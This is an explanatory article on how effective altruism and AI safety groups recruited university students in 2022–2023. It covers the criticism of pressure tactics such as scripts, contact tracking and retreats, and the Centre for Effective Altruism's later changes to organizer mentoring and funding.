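# Reforms to effective altruism and AI safety recruiting after criticism of pressure tactics

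## How were students and researchers recruited before the criticism?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community that uses evidence and reasoning to ask how to do the most good. Its members have put money and careers into reducing global poverty, improving farm animal welfare and preventing catastrophes such as pandemics. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People can work on AI safety without any interest in EA, and many people in EA work on other problems, but by 2022 the two shared many people and much of their funding. On some campuses, the same students recruited for both. In 2022 and 2023, some of those students, and some who had left, publicly objected to the recruiting process, which followed a fairly standard route from a first conversation to a choice of career.

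EA and AI safety overlap because many people in EA accept longtermism, the philosophical view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. They want to do as much good as possible and believe that future people count. Since there may be a great many future people, they conclude that preventing human extinction matters enormously. Those who also believe that advanced AI could cause extinction therefore have a reason to work on AI safety. In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel explained why Open Philanthropy funded student groups. They thought that most people working on longtermist projects had been drawn in by this kind of reasoning. Those people had then spent years, and a good deal of money, working to bring others in the same way.

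Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It paid student organizers from its longtermist budget, through a team once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and later renamed after global catastrophic risks. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports EA groups, runs EA conferences and describes itself as a steward of the community. The Global Challenges Project ran events for student organizers and workshops for students on AI and biotechnology risk. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $687,589 for the project's community-building work, including a summer program for group leaders and a mentorship scheme.

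### Why recruiters went to universities

In late 2021 CEA advertised for full-time "Campus Specialists" to build EA groups at leading universities. It argued that students are still working out what they care about and that most will never again seriously consider so many careers. CEA quoted Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who described the student years as "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans".

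CEA also estimated the dollar value of successful recruiting. It hoped that each of its best specialists would help about ten people a year towards high-impact work, and assumed that each recruit would add $2 million of value a year over a 40-year career. At CEA's discount rate of 20 percent a year, such a career is worth about $10 million today, and ten of them about $100 million. CEA's own figure was around $80 million, which is close to the result if the recruits start a year later. CEA conceded that the total would be several times smaller if it allowed for recruits who would have found EA anyway. The $2 million was a guess, in line with a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice from an EA standpoint. The starting salary for an American specialist with no work experience, $66,900 to $80,000, was still small compared with these estimates.

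Firmer evidence came from Open Philanthropy's survey of 217 people whom it expected to do unusually valuable longtermist work. On average, they first encountered EA or neighboring ideas at college age, and local groups, mostly university ones, appeared most often among the influences they ranked highest. By Bergal and Zabel's preferred metric, however, respondents gave EA groups only 6 to 7 percent of the credit they assigned to all EA-related sources. Student groups received two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or about 4 to 5 percent of the total. The sample was limited to people for whom some route into the work had succeeded, so it left out students who tried a group and disliked it.

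### The usual route in 2022

Recruiters thought of a student's progress as an engagement funnel, a series of stages from first contact to a career change, with fewer people at each stage.

A student might first encounter effective altruism (EA) or AI safety at a table on the main campus path, next to a box of cookies. A university group runs the table. These groups are clubs that introduce people to EA or AI safety, usually organized by students and often supported by outside funding and mentoring. Outside money helps pay for the food and free books. In the first quarter of 2022, for example, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) funded 75 small group projects, for these and other expenses such as technology and event costs.

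At this point, the organizers mostly want Ines's email address. According to *Guide to Tabling*, a manual for such stalls, an hour yields 20 to 25 sign-ups, about a third of the rate at a club fair, and the engineering and computer science end of campus suits groups looking for AI safety recruits. The recommended giveaways include *The Precipice*, a book about threats to human survival, and *Human Compatible*, a book about AI. Brandon Sayler, an organizer at the University of Pennsylvania, added that he would offer passers-by a cookie, then explain with a smile that they first had to hear a short pitch and join the mailing list. The pitch had to fit into 60 to 90 seconds and sound casually passionate, with less about AI killing everybody and more about positive social impact.

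A few days later an organizer invites Ines for coffee, a meeting organizers called a one-on-one. It required little except the organizer's time, and by 2022 outside funders often paid for that. CEA gave stipends to organizers in its program for new groups. Open Philanthropy set starting rates of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for American undergraduates organizing full time, prorated for part-time work.

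Much of the advice on these conversations came from Oxford. *Guide to Successful 1-1s* (Thomas, 2018) told organizers to be friendly, not to attack the other person's views and not to try to win arguments. CEA's resource page *One-on-ones* directed other groups to the guide. But the conversation was also meant to help the person become a more engaged EA. Thomas compared the organizer to grease that reduces friction along the way, and thought that the right book could determine most of the meeting's impact. Thomas advised offering the book as a loan, although the group did not much care about getting it back. The guide also told organizers to avoid any association with religious cults, so some recruiters were evidently worried about how they looked well before 2022.

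Ines then signs up for an introductory fellowship, which is a discussion course rather than a grant or a post. EA groups use it to introduce newcomers to the movement's ideas. EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* says the course usually involves 6 to 10 weeks of readings and discussion in groups of 3 to 10 people. CEA supplied a handbook and paid for help with running the course. Dalton (2022), in *About this handbook*, said the aim was to teach principles and thinking tools and to share some of the arguments for working on particular problems. Dalton also noted that people in EA disagree about how to divide resources between those problems. A later version of the syllabus, *Introductory Program*, begins with careful thinking about how to help, moves to differences in impact and global poverty, and then covers whether animal suffering should count.

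The course was the main part of the route. CEA's *Retrospective* on its accelerator for university groups reports that almost 700 people completed it in 2022. CEA also ran the course online, where about 30 percent of participants dropped out. Between 40 and 50 percent scored at least 9 out of 10 on a multiple-choice exit survey, which CEA took as a sign that the course was conveying the concepts reasonably accurately. Such a quiz can show that people learned the material, but it is a poor measure of whether they felt free to dispute it. As a computer scientist, Ines might have chosen a different course from the same club. *Starting an EA uni group is simple and effective* describes one EA group that in spring 2022 had 50 people in its introductory seminar, 33 in a course on AI safety and 25 reading *The Precipice*.

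The next step was a retreat, a weekend away with talks, career exercises and long private conversations. Student organizers ran many of these with grant money. The Global Challenges Project offered a free three-day workshop in Berkeley over a Thanksgiving break, with travel support. Students interested in EA examined the arguments about AI and biotechnology risk and met professionals from both fields. The organizers hoped that people who already found the arguments interesting would start to act on them. When the organization Kairos later took over the workshops, Topaz credited them with a strong record of motivating talented people to contribute.

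CEA's conferences, EA Global and the smaller EAGx events, brought students together with people who did this work for a living. CEA's plan for its campus centers included a conference with free tickets and travel. Suppose Ines has by now joined the group's committee. She could have claimed back her ticket, travel and accommodation for EA Global London in April 2022, then gone by coach to a farm for three more nights at no charge, under the terms in Global Challenges Project's *About the Group Organiser Summit*. The summit was meant to strengthen her student group as well as her own career plans, so she would have been preparing to recruit others while still being recruited herself.

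The route ends in career advice, often from 80,000 Hours, which is funded by donations and charges nothing. *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (McCurdy and CEA Groups Team, 2022) advised organizers to recruit broadly at the start of term, then concentrate on the members most willing to act on EA ideas, for example by holding sessions where the most committed apply for career advising. The stated reason was that a person who chooses a career by carefully comparing causes may do orders of magnitude more good than one who redirects some donations. Supporting organizations called someone they judged to be strongly committed a highly engaged EA (HEA), and counted HEAs as a sign of a group's success. *One-on-ones* warned that steering people into unsuitable careers could do harm.

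### Established researchers

This route makes little sense for an established machine learning (ML) researcher. CEA valued students because they had not yet settled on a career, and McCurdy and CEA Groups Team also pointed to students' flexibility. A professor or senior engineer already has a specialty, colleagues who depend on her and perhaps a laboratory to fund, and a free book is unlikely to make her reconsider her career choices.

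A researcher also knows more than the recruiter about AI systems. An undergraduate who has finished an eight-week course can guide a newcomer through the arguments for AI risk, but a researcher who trains neural networks will notice at once if the recruiter bluffs about technical details. She risks her reputation too, because colleagues will judge her by the claims she endorses. She can pass on a bad impression of AI safety to students and collaborators, so a poor pitch may put off more than one potential recruit.

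Zabel suspected that people who encountered the empirical case for AI risk without first going through EA would not have come up with recruiting through philosophy. She thought most would simply try to raise awareness among the relevant groups. For ML researchers, that suggests having a respected ML researcher explain AI risk to others in the field's own terms.

### Persuasion and pressure

Trying to change someone's mind is not improper. Thomas suggested that when a newcomer shows interest in one cause, the organizer might send an article about it along with one about a different, potentially more important cause, and explain that the group likes people to explore and challenge their beliefs. The organizer has an obvious preference, but this is persuasion because the newcomer can read both articles, check the claims and disagree.

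Pressure tactics use social reward, urgency or one-sided information, rather than arguments a person can check, to change the person's stated beliefs or career. For example, an organizer might tell a student that all the serious people in the group have switched to AI safety, that the retreat only has places for those ready to do the same, and that she must decide by Friday. These claims could all be true without being evidence about AI.

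Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Sayler's cookie got a minute of attention and an email address, which is far from changing what someone believes. A weekend among admiring new friends could redirect a career even if nobody meant to apply pressure. The organizer's motives are therefore a poor test. It is more useful to ask whether the student had the information and time to reach a different answer, and whether she could do so without losing her friends.

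By July 2022, CEA was already officially advising against pressure. McCurdy and CEA Groups Team warned organizers not to evangelize, rely on guilt or chase people who were drifting away, partly out of concern for epistemics, or how well people form and test their beliefs. Bergal and Zabel worried that ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the ideas could misrepresent them to many students. They had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly. But CEA had also asked its Campus Specialists to find more effective ways of "creating highly-engaged EAs". Organizers could reasonably have followed either message, and the written advice alone doesn't show what happened on campus.

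### What a reform can change

A new handbook is weak evidence that a reform changed what recruiters do, because it records only an intention. Better evidence would come from comparing budgets, course readings and retreat invitations from before and after the reform, and from asking participants, including those who dropped out, what happened to them.

To find out whether outsiders think better of the recruiters, someone has to ask non-members, such as ordinary students or ML researchers, the same questions at different times. Whether they come to events, collaborate or recommend the field to their own students is also evidence. Even a clear shift in opinion would be hard to attribute to a reform, because unrelated events could affect opinion more than the reform did. One such event was the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor.

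Finally, recruiters may come to think better of themselves. Organizers' surveys, retrospectives and forum posts are good evidence of this, and the easiest to collect. CEA reported a net promoter score of +75 for the 2021 pilot of its accelerator, which involved seven university groups. The score is the percentage of respondents who rate their likelihood of recommending a program at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. Because the respondents were organizers taking part in the program, the score suggests that they valued CEA's help, but it doesn't measure what students on their campuses thought of the organizers.

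## What did student organizers and the people they lost object to?

In May 2022, as student recruiting grew quickly, Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* explained why several people who might have joined EA, including Hawking, had kept away from its groups. The post started a long argument among organizers. Its later readers included the president of Columbia University's EA group, who resigned and published *University EA Groups Need Fixing* in August 2023. Hawking wrote mostly about people whom recruiters had put off, while the Columbia president wrote about his own experience as someone they had won over.

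### Students who stayed away

Hawking began by describing four friends. The first went to an introductory talk and now works in a career that 80,000 Hours recommends. She likes EA's ideas and still finds them useful when she faces a big ethical question, but she didn't join because she sensed that she couldn't half-join. The second, at a different university, took the introductory fellowship and came away dissatisfied. The third, a statistician, freely called EA a cult, although as far as Hawking knew he had never been to an EA event. Other mathematicians at the university said similar things. The fourth had just started work on a problem that EA members care about, in a city where many of them live, and had never heard of a local event.

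Hawking had known about EA for years before university and had read some of 80,000 Hours' advice. The local group advertised walks with a committee member to talk about EA and get career guidance. The group seemed to Hawking to be trying too hard, as some student religious groups do. Other students then said confidently that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income, which put Hawking off. Hawking later warmed to the ideas through older members who were interesting to talk to and never tried to convert anyone.

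These cases support different complaints. The fourth friend received too little outreach. The statistician was reacting to a reputation, and Hawking to an advertisement and some gossip. Only the first two friends attended anything, and only the second described something organizers did there.

EA did have a reputation as a cult in at least one place. Replying to Hawking, an organizer who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 described that year's freshers' fair, where clubs recruit new students. People at a neighboring table, run by a related but non-EA group, overheard about ten groups of three who had just left the EA table discussing whether EA was a cult and agreeing that it was. The organizer estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people passed through, so these thirty or so made up 1 to 1.5 percent. The proportion could have been much higher among students who actually spoke to a recruiter, since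 many people may never have stopped to talk about EA and the listeners could count only the remarks they overheard.

Another commenter was reluctant to conclude much from "a few sarcastic teenagers" and wanted to hear instead from capable people who shared some of EA's goals, had thought hard about joining and had decided against it. The Cambridge organizer replied that many of the university's students go on to influential careers, and that the conscientious ones would hear the jokes even if they didn't make them. Groups can also change how they recruit more easily than they can change what they believe. The organizer had the impression, but could no longer confirm, that many of the students had come across EA before the fair. If so, the jokes are evidence that EA already had a bad reputation in Cambridge, but little evidence of whether that day's recruiters did anything wrong.

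The Cambridge organizer asked a few friends of friends why people used the word "cult". They mentioned the many free books by longstanding members, which felt like doctrine, and the impression that membership was all or nothing. Somebody had compared the books to free Bibles in London as early as 2018. A member of the Boston group said that it lends books instead, as Thomas had advised at Oxford. But a mid-career data scientist, who was new to EA and had their own doubts, suspected that people cite the books or the donations to justify a vaguer unease. This commenter found the focus on students "a bit predatory" and was more bothered by how young and like-minded everyone seemed, which lending books wouldn't do much to change.

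### Scripts and contact records

Hawking's most concrete complaint was about organizers who read from prepared scripts when introducing people to EA and tracked students in customer relationship management software, which sales teams use to log their contacts. Some recorded details of private conversations without asking. Hawking found that many organizers did not realize this might seem odd. One of Hawking's friends said he would "run far" from almost any group whose recruiter gave him a speech someone else had written, however harmless the group's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, Hawking proposed that organizers avoid any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it.

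A commenter showed that the scripts existed by linking to the Global Challenges Project's ready-made transcript for an introductory talk and to slides with a suggested script on a resource site for EA groups. Both sources encouraged organizers to adapt the material, but the commenter doubted that many would.

Several people thought Hawking was describing ordinary student life. One had run recruitment for a sorority and done about five years of community organizing, where scripts, contact databases and counts of new members were standard. The sorority called its database a "Potential New Member Sheet". Another commenter was torn, because they would have been a bit creeped out to learn that their old student group kept such records but also knew how hard it is to keep a club going once its leaders graduate.

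Asking permission addresses much of the objection to databases. The former sorority recruiter's current group asks people if it can take notes, explaining that it wants to introduce them to members with similar interests. Another commenter suggested offering to delete the record at any time. The scripts are harder to judge because people had different uses in mind. One commenter had pictured a recruiter reading aloud in a one-on-one, but saw nothing wrong with giving a standard talk to an audience. Another pointed out that groups also used scripts in small discussions. A student in a discussion group reasonably expects the leader to respond to what she has just said, and a leader can't do that by reading from a script.

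Hawking thought both practices came from a habit of persuading people when organizers should have been explaining ideas to them. One organizer admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. This comes close to the definition of a pressure tactic, since the moves would work equally well if the case for AI safety were wrong. One reader rejected the contrast between persuading and explaining, preferring a recruiter who openly says "I want to persuade you" to one who lays out an alarming argument and then pretends not to mind what anybody does about it. On this view, the organizers persuaded badly because they couldn't answer objections.

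### Criticism that nobody answered

Hawking's second friend had run into that problem. In the first session of his fellowship, the organizers laid out the basic arguments and invited criticism. They thanked him for his objection but didn't answer it to his satisfaction. They then built on the claims he still doubted and never came back to the objection. He later used the phrase "too EA" for something that appears to leave the choice to you while steering you towards one answer.

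Organizers who replied to Hawking mostly recognized this. One worried that they had run fellowships the same way. Another remembered leading Bible study groups where members could discuss anything, but the right answer never changed. This commenter sympathized with the facilitators, who have to stay on topic and still make it safe to disagree, and suggested using two leaders, one to argue the EA position and one to moderate and sometimes cut the first one off.

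A commenter who cared about recruiting for AI safety thought the habit was self-defeating. A student who immediately spots a hole in an introductory argument may be the sort of person who could make progress on the research, and few things will discourage her more than a facilitator who can't respond. The facilitator doesn't need to be an expert, and can admit to not knowing, ask a follow-up question, or point the student to an existing discussion of the problem.

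### Alice and Bob

Critics complained that groups treated some newcomers badly. Hawking also argued that this treatment changes who ends up in the community, and illustrated this with two hypothetical students at their first fellowship session.

Alice has argued with communists, the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts. She expects people with a strange new worldview to have arguments she can't immediately refute, because they have practiced and she hasn't, so she suspends judgment. When she disputes some of the assumptions during a session, the facilitators thank her and carry on, which leaves her unimpressed. Bob has arrived at university feeling aimless and would secretly like somebody to tell him what to do with his life. The same session offers him important work and a close group of friends who share his values. He isn't sure how he would tell if the arguments were wrong, and he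 rather wants them to be right.

An organizer who believes her job is to produce committed members will naturally spend the afternoon with Bob. That may be a sensible choice on the day, but if organizers everywhere make it, the community gradually fills with people like Bob.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 questioners like Alice and 1,000 quick accepters like Bob encounter EA groups. There are three stages, perhaps an introductory talk, a fellowship and a retreat. Each stage keeps 30 percent of the questioners and 60 percent of the quick accepters who reach it.

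| | Questioners | Quick accepters | Questioners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After the first stage | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| After the second stage | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| After the third stage | 27 | 216 | 11% |

A quick accepter is twice as likely as a questioner to get through any one stage, and therefore eight times as likely to get through all three. The result depends heavily on the size of that gap. If each stage kept 50 percent of the questioners, 125 would remain and their share would be 37 percent. Hawking claimed only that each group filters slightly against critical people, so this smaller gap may fit the argument better.

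Suppose instead that organizers divide their attention more evenly and each stage keeps 45 percent of both kinds of student, leaving about 91 of each. The groups would have more than three times as many questioners as in the table, but 182 members in total instead of 243. Anyone who judged the groups by the number of highly engaged members would think they had got worse.

Hawking expected the effect to compound, because Bob may become an organizer and recruit in the way that worked on him. Fast growth makes correction harder. If EA doubled in size every year, half its members would have joined within the past year. Organizers would also rarely notice the people they lost. A student who walks out of a talk doesn't usually explain why, and if asked, she may say whatever will get her left alone.

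The argument depends on Alice being a valuable recruit. Hawking cited a survey in which EA leaders ranked government expertise, management, setting priorities, entrepreneurship and social skills above technical expertise in AI among the talents they lacked, and guessed that people who excel at some of these are slower to sign up. A commenter noted that the survey was almost three years old by then. The argument also depends on why Alice leaves. If she examines the arguments carefully and rejects them, the group has lost her without doing anything wrong. Hawking's case requires that some people like Alice would have stayed, or at least contributed, if somebody had answered them.

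The most direct reply came from James, who worked at the Global Challenges Project. James agreed with all of Hawking's practical advice and accepted that organizers gravitate to people who already agree with them, but doubted that a target for committed members was the cause. James said most group leaders had only a few hours a week for organizing alongside their degrees, and lacked the time and patience for someone who disagreed. Their groups were small and "somewhat chaotically run", so they weren't good at maximizing anything. James had also done fervent outreach when new to EA, and had done it badly, baffled that others didn't see what seemed obvious. James's lesson for organizers was "It's not your job to make someone an EA".

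Hawking and James both predict that Alice leaves, but Hawking recommends that organizers change their goal, while James recommends giving student groups more resources so that somebody has time for Alice. The later Columbia case is some evidence against James's explanation, since a paid organizer there still gave his attention to the members who had already reached the favored conclusion.

Others denied that EA wanted people like Bob. One commenter, who had seen discussions of more than 100 candidates for EA jobs and funding, said that how well candidates thought usually mattered far more than how much they agreed. When asked about organizers, the commenter conceded that friendliness could matter more for them, and that the people keenest to run groups might be sociable enthusiasts. A community can therefore hire careful thinkers for research jobs while the organizers who meet newcomers are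 still people like Bob.

The sharpest objection was that Alice and Bob don't exist. The commenter who had dismissed the Cambridge teenagers offered a story that is just as easy to tell, in which EA attracts Cindy, a skeptic, while Dennis, an aimless believer, wanders off to another table at the fair. Hawking had called the model speculative and was not ready to claim that the harm was happening.

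### A new priority after one retreat

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* recounts how its author first heard about Columbia's EA group as a freshman. Rumors that it was a cult intrigued him. He took the introductory fellowship in the spring, loved it, and asked the organizers how to get more involved. Three months after joining, he attended an EA Global conference in San Francisco, where he had about thirty one-on-one meetings and felt welcome. He then went to a retreat for people building longtermist groups.

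He felt lost at the retreat. People kept talking about ideas he had never come across, and he mostly nodded and said "that makes sense". He knew he shouldn't change his beliefs too much after any one conversation, but almost everybody told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. After several months and some rereading of EA's critics, including Hawking, he decided that he had been "duped".

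He thought that two features of retreats make people easier to persuade. Newcomers are in an unfamiliar place among people they want to impress, so disagreeing with the organizers feels risky. They also spend five days hearing confident claims about subjects they barely know, with no time to check them, because reading the counterarguments would mean missing the conversations they came for. If they look into the arguments at home, they start from the high confidence they picked up at the retreat.

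The social rewards continued at later EA events, where people approved when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and nobody asked him why. When he later said he might not be a longtermist, he had to defend himself. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, replied under the Columbia post that he too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. Another commenter had met a fairly new member of a university group who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause, but who named mental health when asked for their actual priority.

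Other people had experienced the reverse. One remembered that senior members didn't take them seriously because they gave sloppy reasons for agreeing, and another said that senior people in the San Francisco area had pressed them with counterarguments about AI risk. One commenter reconciled these accounts by suggesting that the easy approval comes mainly from group leaders and fellow students, in casual conversations where worrying about AI is normal and people question only unusual opinions. A student could therefore get a lot of approval before meeting anyone who tests her reasoning.

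The Columbia president had applied the same pressure himself. At the end of a fellowship he led, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, though neither of the last two had any background in AI. He urged the AI safety pair to apply for conferences, Global Challenges Project workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three. He also hosted a retreat for new members from four universities. He thought the atmosphere was good but left feeling he had failed, because he hadn't convinced anybody to take EA seriously.

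Some readers disputed his interpretation of the five answers. One wrote that two out of five is hardly groupthink, and that a better test would be whether those students could explain their view in their own words. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they may worry most about the climate. These are fair objections to treating the students' choice as a warning sign, but they don't address his next step, which was to sort the five by their answers and invest in two of them.

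In the same post, the Columbia president suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, and that people become highly engaged mainly because they already saw the world much as EA does. If he was right, the fellowship mostly finds people like Bob rather than changing them, which would weaken the charge of manipulation and strengthen Hawking's argument about selection. Training facilitators to be less pushy would also make little difference unless groups changed whom they invite to the next stage. His own conversion does not fit this theory well, since he says the retreat changed his mind. Perhaps retreats influence people more than weekly discussions do.

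### The case for retreats

EA organizers had valued retreats because they could change people's lives quickly. In *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, Trevor Levin (2022) argued that retreats might deserve to be a group's top priority. Levin thought students in a classroom treated ideas as an intellectual exercise, and kept meeting people who had broadly accepted EA's reasoning but carried on as before until they realized at a retreat that they ought to change their lives. A shift that might have taken months or years could happen in a day or two. Asked how often this happened, Levin guessed, without much confidence, that 5 to 10 percent of attendees made a major change, such as moving from climate policy to threats to human survival. That would be two or three people at a retreat of about 32 that Levin had helped to run.

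The surviving version of Levin's post recommends that newcomers make up less than half of those attending, alongside people who are "already pretty knowledgeable about EA". A 2022 comment preserves what seems to be the original wording, which called for lots of people "already 'on board'", at least a few of them moderately charismatic. Levin wanted these people there to encourage newcomers to act on their existing values. But to an undecided newcomer, most of the others would seem to have already made up their minds.

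Jessica McCurdy, the leader of CEA's university groups team, defended retreats in a reply to the Columbia post, though she was not speaking for the whole organization. She apologized to its author, who had attended one of CEA's summits, and called retreats "high-variance interventions", meaning they can go very well or very badly. She rejected the idea that they work mainly by disabling people's judgment. She argued that students rarely have time in an ordinary week to think about big ideas and what to do about them, and that at a retreat they can meet people who have built careers on those ideas. Her own first retreats were intense and she often felt out of place, but she found them hugely valuable. She said it helped that she could go home to a community that would argue with her, and she wanted other attendees to have that too.

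McCurdy's reply answers part of the complaint. Friends outside EA give a student somewhere to test a new belief and make it easier for her to drop it. But they can't help much during the five days, when she has no opposing arguments to read and no time to read them. A former worker at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, described a more demanding safeguard. The center's workshops deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to open people's minds, but taught only methods of reasoning. The commenter never saw staff apply those methods to AI safety, although many staff were extremely worried about it. The commenter was alarmed to learn that EA retreats were moving people towards a particular cause.

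Levin withdrew the recommendation on August 24, 2023, partly because *University EA Groups Need Fixing* had linked to it critically and seemed to have a point. Levin had also come to think that retreats cost more than they had seemed to, and that groups should focus on learning and working together on campus. Levin still thought workshops with a specific audience and purpose could be useful, such as those introducing people interested in AI policy to people who work on it in Washington.

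Later evidence on retreats is more favorable. Amalie Farestvedt, an intern at CEA, reviewed 15 retreats in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (2024), using feedback surveys, budgets and interviews with 11 organizers and four attendees. Attendees mostly valued the friendships. They also often listed taking certain causes more seriously as a benefit, which is the effect the Columbia president came to regret. An obvious weakness is that groups generally handed out the surveys on the last day. The Columbia president went home from his retreat convinced and developed doubts only months later, so such a survey would probably have recorded him as a success.

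Farestvedt thought that retreats work mainly by turning acquaintances into friends, who then feel at home in the group, stay longer and may become organizers. Most student clubs hope for something similar, but in an EA group, friendships can come to depend on members' opinions. The Columbia president considered it a bad sign if people feared losing a friend once they stopped seeming impactful, and Hawking had warned organizers against rewarding people with respect and company for saying that AI safety is a big deal.

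### How much the anecdotes can show

Nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal, as critics immediately pointed out. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada recognized nothing in the Columbia post. The Waterloo group ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody, and helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. The organizer suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a more accurate title. The Columbia president had said that his views came mainly from his own group and from conversations with organizers at other selective American universities. Other readers described similar experiences. One had helped restart a university group and then left it, feeling that nobody would engage with criticism of AI safety and that members who prioritized AI safety got more recognition. Another found the description of retreats almost disconcertingly familiar.

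People who reply to a forum post are a poor sample of students. Hawking's friends probably shared Hawking's tastes, and organizers mostly hear from the members who stayed. These stories are enough to show that the practices occurred at several universities and that some thoughtful people hated them, but we can't infer from them how common that reaction is or whether the students who left were more critical than those who stayed.

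In December 2022 a further post, *Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena*, objected that people in EA too readily accept theories of group behavior that are intuitively appealing and come with a few anecdotes. Its first example was "evaporative cooling", the idea that a group becomes more extreme on average when doubters leave. Hawking had put an essay on that idea at the top of a recommended reading list. The objection applies equally to the case for warm, intensive recruiting, because the belief that it produces excellent researchers also rested largely on appealing stories. The post made an exception for people who get quick, reliable feedback on their theories. Student organizers seldom get such feedback, because the people who could correct them have usually left.

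Several commenters wanted proper data. One, whose organization, Rethink Priorities, was planning research on how people see EA, complained that members kept mistaking their close friends' opinions for everyone's. Testing the selection argument would require more specific data on how critically students think when they first make contact and who is still there a year later. As a simpler first step, Hawking suggested offering pizza to people who had dropped out of the fellowship and asking them what went wrong.

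## How did support for university groups change in response?

McCurdy's August 2023 reply to the Columbia post discussed retreats and also explained how CEA decided which organizers to support and what it paid them. She told the Columbia president that he was "certainly not alone" and that her team had been following the same problems for a while. Some of what she described was already in place, so it can't all have been a response to him.

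CEA's interviewers tried to check whether applicants understood the arguments for their own claims and the common arguments against them, partly by raising several counterarguments. According to McCurdy, CEA most often turned groups away because their organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them. It told these applicants to read more and apply again. She admitted that the interviews let some unsuitable people through. CEA also knowingly accepted some students who hadn't grasped an important argument, because it expected students to still be learning. It did look for people who knew what they didn't understand.

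This addresses the complaint of Hawking's second friend, whose facilitators thanked him for his objection and moved on, because people who have already thought about an objection are more likely to have an answer. It does less to address the Columbia president's behavior, since he could have known every counterargument and still favored the students who chose AI safety.

### Mentors for new organizers

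CEA had started training new organizers before the criticism. Its University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP) was for two or three volunteers at any university who wanted to get a new group through its first semester. Starting with the 2021 pilot, CEA gave them templates, training, calls and funding. When the program was new, a CEA staff member wrote that the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees covered about 100 groups. They couldn't keep up with every group, and UGAP was meant to add "a lot more oversight and support".

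The program then grew quickly. In 2022 CEA tried out a starter program for groups that might later join UGAP, and 81 groups took part. CEA was glad of the rapid growth but acknowledged that its staff were stretched and that organizers found the two programs confusing. In the spring of 2022 it also began a small pilot of the Organizer Support Program (OSP), which offered existing groups mentoring but no stipend.

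In the fall of 2023, CEA received 147 applications for the two programs and accepted 111 people, about three-quarters (CEA 2023). UGAP was harder to get into, accepting 43 people from 85 applications. OSP accepted 68 people although only 62 had applied to it, presumably because it took some UGAP applicants. CEA thought most of those it rejected weren't yet able or comfortable enough to talk about complicated EA ideas, which fits McCurdy's account.

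CEA had also raised its standard for admission, but it gave reduced funding as the reason. FTX had collapsed the previous November. A funder would become more selective whether it had less to spend or was worried about pushy organizers, so the stricter standard is weak evidence that CEA was responding to its critics. CEA planned to compare its ratings of applicants with how they later did as organizers. That would be a good test of the interviews if it took account of the students each organizer put off.

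In 2024 CEA merged UGAP into its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* and invited applications even from students starting a group from scratch. Suppose Ines, the computer science student, wanted to revive her university's group in the fall of 2026. Under OSP's terms, she should already have spent at least 20 hours engaging with EA ideas "in a high-quality way". An eight-week introductory fellowship involves 16 to 32 hours of reading and discussion, so finishing one would roughly meet that requirement.

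Ines would fill in a form and record herself answering four short questions. CEA's *Apply for OSP Fall '26!* (2026) says this should take 45 to 60 minutes and may be followed by a call. CEA says it screens for familiarity with EA and the potential to lead difficult discussions. McCurdy's interviewers challenged answers on the spot, but nobody can do that with a recording. If Ines didn't get a call, she could be accepted without having to respond to an objection she hadn't prepared for.

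Once accepted, Ines would have a one-hour kickoff and at least three one-hour calls with a mentor. The four workshops are optional, though CEA recommends that she keep talking to the mentor every week or two. New organizers also get a sample plan for the semester and a workshop on running their first fellowship. The basic commitment is about four hours of contact, which could be enough for a mentor to correct a bad plan but not to learn how Ines treats a skeptical freshman later in the semester.

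The mentors work part-time and come from within the community, according to CEA's *Apply to mentor EA groups* (2026). The person who came to run OSP had organized the Manchester group for two years, received mentoring through the program, and then mentored more than ten groups. Such mentors understand organizers' problems, but EA groups also worked for them. They learn about a group mainly from its organizers. In its published terms, CEA doesn't ask mentors to visit the group or speak to its current or former members, which would be hard at this scale. OSP worked with 189 organizers from 34 countries in 2024, when CEA's Uni Groups Team had fewer than three full-time staff.

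### The pilot at ten universities

In July 2024, CEA began giving closer attention to a few universities, working with 15 organizers at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge. It gave each organizer a mentor before the academic year began, held a planning retreat in Boston that August, and scheduled a November workshop on what to offer students after the introductory fellowship (CEA, 2024). The work took about 20 percent of the team's time. CEA had previously focused on leading universities through its paid Campus Specialist program, which ended in 2022. It referred people who had wanted those jobs to Open Philanthropy's fellowship for organizers.

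CEA describes the pilot groups as "principles-first", meaning they are supposed to teach general ideas, such as paying attention to how many individuals a problem affects and recognizing tradeoffs, without committing members to a particular cause. CEA wants students to test their ideas and change their minds. This directly addresses the complaint that groups steered newcomers towards AI safety, although CEA still set targets for how many highly engaged members each group should produce.

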